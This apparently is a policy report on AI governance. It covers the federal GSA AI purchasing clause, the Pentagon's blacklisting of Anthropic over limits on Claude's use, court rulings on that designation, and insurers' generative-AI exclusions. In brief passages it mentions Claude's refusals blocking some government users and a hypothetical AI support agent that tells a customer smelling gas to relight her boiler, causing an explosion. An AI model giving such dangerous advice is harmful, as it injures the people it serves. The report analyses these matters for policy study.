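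All three versions require a contractor to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases its bias or makes it less truthful. This is the term closest to frontier safety. If a developer loosened the filter that stops its model from writing malware, the agencies using the model would soon find out and could suspend it. But the contractor can report the change after making it, and the notice goes to the officials who manage the contract, not to the public or to CAISI, the federal center that tests frontier models.

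Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out a gap when contractors resell another company's model. If that company retires the model, the contractor only has to notify the government within five business days and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor.

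The clause also requires contractors to provide a summary of an AI agent's recorded intermediate actions and the sources it consulted. Officials must be able to retrieve this summary through software. It could help an agency notice that its agent had gone beyond its instructions. Under the clause, however, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", and it covers only steps the system already records. If the system lacks a required function when the contract begins, the contractor need only make its best efforts to build it and offer a temporary substitute.

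### Government testing and a ban on refusals

Under the final text, the government may run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The drafts said the government need not reveal the tests to the vendor, which would make them harder to game. CAISI's specialists could use this right to measure how well a model hacks, but the clause does not require anyone to run such a test and sets no score a model must reach. The right covers the product as agencies use it, and by then the developer may already have released the underlying model to everyone else.

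One term in the March draft could have made models more dangerous. It barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require the vendor to retrain the model or change its weights. A model trained to refuse to help with a biological weapon could therefore have kept refusing. But developers also run separate filters that block such requests, and a vendor might have had to switch those off for government users.

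According to Letson and colleagues, the June revision left this ban largely unchanged. Will's detailed account of the final text does not mention the ban. The ban addresses whether a vendor may limit what officials do with its model, a question also at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Safety measures the clause omits

The clause does not require a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, to have independent experts evaluate the model before release, or to protect the weights from theft. It sets no conditions for internal deployment, so a company could obey every term while running experimental agents in a badly isolated sandbox. It also does not require the safety plan that California's SB 53 already makes the largest developers publish.

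Only three of the clause's terms bear on frontier risk: the notice of weaker guardrails, the records of agents' actions and the government's right to test. Their usefulness depends on what officials do with the information. In June, GSA changed the clause's title from safeguarding "Artificial Intelligence Systems" to safeguarding "Data", which describes its purpose more accurately.

GSA could fill part of the gap by requiring a vendor to certify that it has followed its own published safety plan for every model it sells to agencies. California already requires the largest developers to have such a plan, so the extra cost would be small. A false certification could lead to a False Claims Act suit, and employees would have a financial reason to report it.

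Vendors would probably object that such safety terms don't belong in a commercial purchase. When an agency buys commercial products, federal law requires it to use terms that are customary in the market, as far as practicable. Palantir, which sells a data platform that runs other companies' models, made that argument against the June draft, calling the obligations "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The argument would be weaker against tests for dangerous capabilities, since the leading developers already run them. But it would be strong against any precaution that goes beyond current industry practice, which is where outside pressure is most needed.

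### How GSA softened the neutrality rule

Under the March draft, vendors could not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". In June, GSA deleted that example and defined the forbidden conduct more precisely. A contractor could not deliberately embed partisan judgments through its choice of training data, fine-tuning or the standing instructions it gave the model. This rule would have affected companies that configured models as well as those that trained them.

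Vendors and civil liberties groups both objected. A company can check whether a model gives the right date for a battle, but people disagree about which account of abortion or immigration is neutral. An official could also change the standard after the company had signed. The penalty added to the problem because, in both drafts, a contractor had to pay for removing its model only if the government ended the contract over the neutrality principles, with no equivalent charge for weakening a safety guardrail.

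GSA removed most of the neutrality language from the final text. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes and thought they reflected how unworkable the requirement had been (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). GSA could not drop the requirement completely because the executive order still binds agencies.

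The shorter text still requires vendors to provide documents about the unbiased AI principles on request, and still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could use that vague phrase to reject a company whose output they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also saw some room for political pressure, but much less than under the old rule.

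The final text caps a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25 percent of the affected order, so a contractor would owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order. The cap makes the risk easier to price, but it also means contractors will usually have more reason to worry about losing the customer or facing a False Claims Act suit than about the removal charge.

### Responsibility for other companies' models

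Flow-down terms require a contractor to pass its own duties on to its suppliers. The June revision divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and gave each group its own duties. This division was a problem for platform companies such as Palantir, which said it was "irrational" to hold it responsible for every aspect of a model it did not control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, argued that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or stop a commercial developer from reviewing data.

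The rules also threatened to exclude open models. Nvidia complained that a developer that only published a model's weights might have to accept duties to a government it had never dealt with. Because the developer could not do so, agencies would effectively lose access to the model. In July, more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had signed a letter urging the government to protect open-weight models. They argued that outsiders can inspect these models, while closed ones may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect.

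Nvidia proposed that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. Under the final text, duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but only has to make "best efforts" to vet its suppliers.

This rule makes sense for protecting data but is less suitable for frontier safety, because the company that trained a model usually knows most about its dangers, even if it never sees a government document. If a contractor downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, the developer has no obligations to the government under the clause. A future safety term would need to apply to the developer, or at least require the contractor to obtain the developer's test results.

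GSA also relaxed its rules on foreign AI. The March draft banned any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled, which could have excluded ordinary open-source code. The June revision required contractors to maximize their use of models from US companies that no adversary government controls, but allowed incidental foreign components if they created no security risk. The software trade group BSA asked GSA to remove the restrictions on open-source components.

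Under the final text, contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down to open-source components or to "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and data as well as the weights. The exception does not cover models released only as weights, so most of the leading Chinese open models do not qualify, because their developers rarely release training data. The distinction has some basis in security, because inspectors can look for deliberately planted flaws in published training data but would struggle to find them in weights alone. However, it is a poor guide to whether a model would be dangerous in a criminal's hands.

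### California's conditions for AI vendors

California began setting AI purchasing rules before the federal government adopted its clause. In September 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop guidelines for buying generative AI, and the state published them in March 2024. Bidders must disclose whether their product includes generative AI and fill in a factsheet about it. The state can then add special terms to the contract or reject a bid that presents an unacceptable risk. It can also disqualify a bidder that hides its use of AI.

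In March 2026, Newsom issued another order, which told agencies to recommend certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. These certifications don't bind vendors until the state puts them into its contracts. They also address harm to users and the public from ordinary products, not the escape of an experimental agent.

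Under a 2023 Connecticut law, state agencies may not start using an AI system until they have assessed whether it would cause unlawful discrimination. The law does not directly require vendors to supply evidence for this assessment, but a vendor that wants the sale has a reason to provide it.

States have more legal freedom as buyers than as regulators, and the White House has promised that its preemption bill would leave their purchasing alone. But in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's policy of refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. It held that the state was punishing conduct that federal law governed, not simply choosing a supplier. If Congress preempted state rules on model development, California could probably still require tests of the chatbot it was buying, but it would have much more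 trouble refusing to buy from any company that conducted risky research on other models.

### How much influence a government buyer has

Frontier developers earn little of their revenue from government contracts. Anthropic's federal price for Claude was $1 per user until the end of October 2026, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). At that price, covering two million users, roughly the whole federal civilian workforce, would have brought in $2 million. In 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic and three other frontier developers larger contracts, worth up to $200 million each. If the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full amount within a year, that would have been less than 1.5 percent of the company's annualized revenue in February 2026, which was $14 billion.

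AI developers may earn more from federal agencies now that agencies are starting to pay for what they use. OpenAI replaced its flat fee with usage-based pricing in September (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Anthropic followed in October with a 40 percent discount on usage and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Without a minimum, agencies can stop buying from a developer that displeases them, but they have not committed to buying enough to justify an expensive precaution.

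The near-zero prices suggest that developers value federal customers for more than immediate revenue. Civil servants who get used to a model may keep using it at full price, and a government contract can reassure buyers such as banks and hospitals. A developer might accept a safety term to keep those advantages even if the contract earned little. But if the terms became too burdensome, it could sell elsewhere. Some companies warned during the summer that they might look for government business outside GSA, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, said that parts of the final text could still discourage technology companies from selling to agencies.

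Purchasing terms can spread well beyond government, as they did with cars. In 1964, Congress told the General Services Administration (GSA) to set safety standards for the vehicles the government bought. Carmakers soon put many of the required features, such as padded dashboards, into ordinary models, because it was cheaper to build one car for everyone than a special version for the government. The first national standards, in 1967, drew on GSA's.

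Separate versions are much cheaper to make with software. A developer can keep federal data on isolated servers and leave its consumer product unchanged, so most of GSA's data terms need not affect other customers. Some buyers may copy the terms anyway. Zava urges private companies to put the notice and trial periods into their own contracts, but this advice isn't evidence that any have done so. Tests for dangerous capabilities, which GSA has yet to require, would spread more easily because a developer can run them once on the underlying model and every customer benefits from any flaw it fixes.

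## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

A large buyer can also press a developer to remove safeguards. In the winter of 2025–26, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. The department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems.

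### The terms before the dispute

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The military's version of Anthropic's usage policy always banned the two disputed uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It was otherwise looser than the commercial policy, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company a major contract in July 2025.

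The two bans relied on the customer's promise to follow them rather than on technical blocks. Anthropic makes Claude Gov for national security users, but it cannot read the military's prompts or shut the model down. The commercial version's monitoring software can sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov's only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. If an officer broke the terms, Anthropic would probably find out only from a leak or a news report.

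### From negotiation to blacklisting

In the fall of 2025, the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

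Two episodes made the department more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared that Anthropic might cut off its software mid-mission. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department the company had no objection to that use.

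On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new term. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the department would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

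Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the announcement would have forced Amazon and Google, which both sell to the military, to stop supplying Anthropic with computing power.

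The department completed the paperwork afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

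### How the designation works

Hegseth relied on two statutes, section 3252 of Title 10 and section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code. Both required him to find in writing that excluding the supplier was necessary to protect national security by reducing supply-chain risk, and that no milder measure was reasonably available. Differences between the statutes decided the lawsuits.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
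|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Technology it covers | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Steps before exclusion | Consult officials and explain to Congress why milder measures won't do | Notify the supplier and let it respond, unless the need is urgent |
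| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Position in December 2026 | Set aside | In force |

Both statutes apply to contractors' work for the department. A company that sells the army a planning tool that runs on Claude has to replace the model, but neither statute bars its marketing staff from using Claude to write advertisements. An engineer who uses Claude to help write the planning tool's code is a harder case. The rules under section 3252 cover a contractor's equipment if the contract requires its use, or requires it to a significant extent, but not equipment the contractor acquired incidentally.

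The March 5 memo told officials to write the ban into all current and future defense contracts. A contractor that can't easily tell which of its staff use Claude on military work may decide to drop it everywhere. After the appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider that step, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic can therefore lose customers that the law would allow it to keep. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company had no basis in either statute, as the government's lawyers later conceded.

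### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit can review a section 4713 designation. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the other measures. She suspended them on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The department had worked with Anthropic for two years without recording a supply-chain concern, and raised one only after the dispute became public. In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

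Lin also held that the government should have heard Anthropic's side before acting. Michael's main fear was that the company could disable Claude during an operation, but Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has deployed it. The government eventually stopped defending that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that the department tests each new version before deciding whether to deploy it.

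Lin concluded that Congress meant section 3252 to address covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had failed to explain why milder measures would not work. She set aside the designation and blocked Hegseth's wider ban and most agencies' use of Trump's order. She did not require the department to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

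The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government and on April 8 refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military purchasing during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and that these restrictions had more than once blocked requests from government users. One of those users was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under section 4713 even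 with good intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

Katsas accepted that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, but said the military would need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic's training. He thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer to break with Anthropic completely rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. He also found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He considered any failure to give earlier notice harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and Hegseth had rejected it in June.

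Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

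Differences in the wording of the two statutes explain much of the disagreement between the courts, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about speech. Lin has the better evidence on that question, because Michael's memo names Anthropic's public statements as a reason for the designation. However, Katsas was judging a narrower measure than Lin was. Anthropic's refusal is a plausible reason to keep Claude out of military systems, but it hardly explains why Trump also banned Claude at the housing finance regulator.

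The majority's reading could apply well beyond this dispute. Anthropic also trains Claude not to help make biological or nuclear weapons, and other frontier developers train similar refusals into their models. If a refusal that denies the government a function counts as manipulation, an ordinary safeguard could help justify excluding its developer. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the D.C. Circuit showed considerable deference on those points.

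On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December, no decision on the petition and no settlement had been reported. The military exclusion under section 4713 therefore remained in force, while civilian agencies could still buy Claude.

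### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The department's best argument is about democratic control. Voters choose the president, Congress funds the military and writes its rules, and courts can hear claims that it broke them, but nobody elected Amodei. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military faces operational uncertainty when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. A commander defending a base against a drone swarm can't wait for a company to approve an exception. Katsas took this danger seriously, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

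This argument gives the department a strong reason to choose another supplier but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic, particularly since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military switch. It also assumes that existing law sets the right limits. Amodei argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered. For example, agencies can buy Americans' location data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and a model could combine it with other records to track millions of people.

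Anthropic's case for the ban on autonomous weapons is mainly technical. Its staff know how Claude fails, and they judged that it was not yet reliable enough to select targets when a mistake might kill the wrong people. An aircraft maker could similarly refuse to approve its plane for a maneuver that might break the wings. The comparison fits surveillance less well, because Anthropic objected to that partly on moral grounds and might have done so even if Claude worked perfectly.

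Anthropic's supporters also fear that the designation will silence others. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing. Lin gave that argument little weight because she had suspended most of the measures within a month. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain Anthropic's military business.

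### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It agreed to "all lawful purposes" use but said it had kept limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The clauses OpenAI published relied heavily on existing law. Its models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy required human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood, so the department could not loosen the limit by changing its policy. But the main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not require a person to approve every strike. OpenAI's limit therefore allows some weapons that Anthropic's would have ruled out.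 OpenAI also kept control of its safety software and ran its models only in the cloud. In an internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract change before using the models. These changes brought OpenAI's surveillance limit much closer to Anthropic's, although the word "intentional" could permit collection that the department calls accidental.

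xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard in February without announcing any exceptions. Google reportedly signed a classified agreement in April that allows "any lawful government purpose". It states that the models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Both OpenAI and Google had once drawn firmer lines. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

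OpenAI's surveillance limit remained the most intact, perhaps because the public objected to the first version. The limits on autonomous weapons remained mainly as references to rules the military already had. The department's willingness to write such clauses also suggests it objected less to the subject of Anthropic's limits than to a company setting limits independently of the law.

### Safety terms that depend on the buyer

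The department quickly reversed its position under the same president. It awarded Anthropic the July 2025 contract while both bans were in place, then demanded their removal that fall. In 2020, during Trump's first term, the department had adopted ethical principles for AI that called for reliable systems and human responsibility. In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Later secretaries could restore stricter terms and remove them again just as easily.

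Courts offer only limited protection against such reversals. They can stop officials from punishing a supplier illegally, but they generally can't make the government accept the supplier's terms. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the military can keep using OpenAI's models under OpenAI's weaker limit on autonomous weapons. A statute restricting those weapons would be more durable, because it would bind the military whichever company supplied the model, and elected officials would have set the limit.

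Developers can make a separate version of a model for the military, as Anthropic did, so that military demands don't affect the product their other customers use. But the military may then get the model with the fewest safeguards, even though its uses are the most dangerous.

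## How insurers set conditions and exclude AI risks

The Pentagon used its position as a customer to weaken an AI developer's safeguards, but insurers normally want stronger safeguards because they pay when those safeguards fail. Insurers can't order a company to do anything, but many businesses can't operate without insurance, so an insurer's conditions can work much like regulation. Banks, for example, require insurance before they lend on a building, and customers often want proof of it before they hire a contractor. So far, however, American insurers have responded to AI mainly by preparing to exclude its risks from coverage.

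### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer's influence begins with the application form. Cyber insurers, for example, are likely to ask whether a company has a chief security officer and trains its staff, and they ask larger organizations for more information, according to *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020). An insurer can check the answers with an audit or inspection before deciding whether to offer cover and on what terms. Those terms include a limit on what the insurer will pay and often a deductible, which is the part of each loss that the customer bears.

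A customer that gives a false answer can lose its cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers said the company had used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation.

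Insurers need these tools partly because full cover can remove a customer's reason to be careful, a problem in Shavell's model usually called moral hazard.

### Can insurance make companies safer than no insurance?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Once an insurer has collected the premium, every accident it prevents saves it money. It also sees claims from thousands of customers, so it may know better than any one of them which precautions work. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they compare premiums that vary with safety to a tax on risk. A company takes a precaution if the discount is worth more than the cost, so no official has to decide whether everyone should take it. In their examples, pollution insurers send engineers to inspect landfills, and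 car insurers give discounts of about 20 percent for a tracking device that deters thieves.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who also study insurance law, replied in 2022 that this theory uses the wrong comparison. An insurer reduces overall risk only if it makes a company more careful than it would have been without cover, and they think insurers seldom manage that. If cover makes a company careless and the insurer's conditions then restore some of its care, the conditions have only offset part of the risk that the cover added.

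Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that moral hazard is a problem but argues that insurance can still help where companies had too little reason to be careful in the first place. An insurer that covers a whole street has to consider the danger of fire spreading between houses, which a homeowner may ignore. An AI company that could never pay for a disaster similarly ignores part of the harm. Trout did this research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up where he now works.

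Trout also points out that even a crude premium usually rises with the amount of business a customer does. This could fill a gap that Shavell found in negligence law, which generally ignores how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. A firm that gave its AI agents ten times as much work would pay more, even if the insurer knew nothing about its safeguards. But the insurer can lose no more than the policy's limit. A $50 million policy could greatly change the incentives of a small software company but would barely affect those of a frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

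### What cyber insurers did after the ransomware losses

Cyber insurance is the closest test of the two theories. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market, in the hope that insurers would spread good security through conditions and discounts. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurers largely failed to do this. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which can't reveal that a company has set up its encryption badly or left a few old accounts unprotected. Most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little.

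In 2019 and 2020, insurers faced a surge of claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers had not predicted the surge, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). They also became stricter about security. According to Trout, cyber insurers now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. They have also begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire.

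Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard, though that date is probably too early. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that minimum requirements could have spread such controls much sooner and reduced the surge in ransomware losses. Before those losses, insurers were competing for customers and had little leverage to require the controls. Ben-Shahar and Logue were therefore partly right, since large claims did lead insurers to demand precautions, but only after the damage had occurred.

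It is harder to tell whether the new demands reduced attacks. Among the largest US cyber insurers, the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, fell from about 66 percent in 2021 to about 45 percent in 2022. Higher premiums could explain the whole improvement, because doubling premiums halves the ratio if claims stay the same. Insurers also struggle to learn which controls work. Schwarcz and Wolff report that claims files often don't record which safeguards a victim had, because the lawyers overseeing the investigation worry that plaintiffs could use the record in court.

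AI insurers will find few existing precautions to require. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to underwriters, studied 357 publicly reported AI incidents and found that in 329 of them no standard cyber control would have helped (Hinton, 2026, in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her sample is not representative, but she explains convincingly that multi-factor authentication can confirm who gave an AI agent an instruction, but not whether the agent made a sensible decision.

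Past claims will also be a poor guide to future losses. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase during a one-year policy. One advantage for AI insurers is that they can cheaply test a customer's system before anything goes wrong.

### Silent cover and the Verisk exclusions

Most insurance for AI accidents is "silent", meaning that an older policy covers the loss because it neither names nor excludes AI. According to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), a general liability policy may cover a crash by a self-driving car, and employment practices insurance may cover discrimination by a hiring tool. Jones Day represents policyholders, so it has reason to interpret old policies broadly, but insurers clearly take the risk seriously too.

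Insurers worry that they never charged for AI risk, and that one fault could produce many claims at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a faulty AI inspection camera that lets through thousands of defective products before anyone notices. A flaw in a popular model could cause losses across many unrelated businesses, since three developers supply more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

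Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard forms on which about 82 percent of US property and casualty policies are based, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add ISO's generative AI exclusions to general liability policies, the basic cover for businesses that injure other people or damage their property. Some insurers have written broader exclusions for other kinds of policy.

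| Exclusion | Policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Claims against directors and officers, or over professional mistakes | Any loss connected with AI |

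Verisk's forms apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which they define as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". That definition would include ChatGPT and most AI agents, but probably not a simple program that only sorts images.

Berkley's definition of AI also includes systems that produce predictions or recommendations, so a spam filter could count as AI. The exclusion, as quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. A company could therefore lose cover because of a supplier's AI. Because the exclusion includes "development", an AI developer with such a policy would have almost no cover for its main business. Another policy, which the law firm Haynes Boone quotes without naming the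 insurer, excludes claims "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI, along with the cost of defending them.

### How many insurers have adopted the exclusions

The best count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance seller that searched the forms insurers file with state regulators. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force (Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Minnesota was the only state without one. Trout and colleagues say regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such forms. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed Verisk's exclusions or their own versions by April.

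That last detail comes from Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. The data do not establish the headline's claim, because Trades Coverage counted filings, not policies. An insurer that filed one form in every state would create about 50 records, so fewer than 50 insurers could account for all the filings in force. Each insurer might attach the exclusion to every policy it sells or to none. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them (Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

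The broadest form has begun to appear on policies, according to the insurance broker Gallagher in *What construction companies should know*. The true number could be higher than the filings suggest, because many specialty insurers don't have to file their forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Jergler, expects rapid adoption but says that broad exclusions could drive away customers who use AI everywhere, and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk.

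### What counts as "arising out of" AI

Almost any modern business accident could have some connection with generative AI. If a builder uses it only to estimate how much steel a balcony needs, and the balcony collapses because the estimate was wrong, the exclusion plainly applies. It should not apply if the builder used AI only to write the invoice. Many accidents fall between these two cases, such as one in which AI produced a schedule that left a crew too little time to check its work.

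Insurers can rely on decisions that read "arising out of" broadly. California courts have often required only a minimal causal connection, even when the phrase appears in an exclusion. New York courts tend to ask whether the claim would exist but for the excluded cause, a test that still excludes many claims. Policyholders can cite the opposing rule that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and expect insurers to write them clearly. Courts have not settled how these principles apply to Verisk's forms, which have been available for less than a year.

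The policyholder often won't know, or be able to prove, how much the AI contributed. A builder, for example, may not have kept the prompt, and an employee may have changed the AI's figure before using it. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing records could hurt the insurer more than the policyholder, and give a company that keeps poor records an advantage over one that logs everything its AI does.

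### One accident, with and without the exclusion

Suppose a heating company lets an AI agent answer customers' messages. A customer writes that her boiler has gone out and she can smell gas, and the agent tells her to relight it. The explosion burns her and damages her house. She sues for $800,000. The company has a general liability policy with a limit of $1 million, no deductible and no other exclusion that applies.

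Without the AI exclusion, the policy covers her claim because it involves an accident, an injury and damaged property. The insurer hires lawyers for the company and pays the $800,000 if she wins. It would do the same if a human receptionist had given the advice. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer can refuse to pay anything because the AI agent's answer led directly to the explosion. The company then has to pay its own lawyers and any damages.

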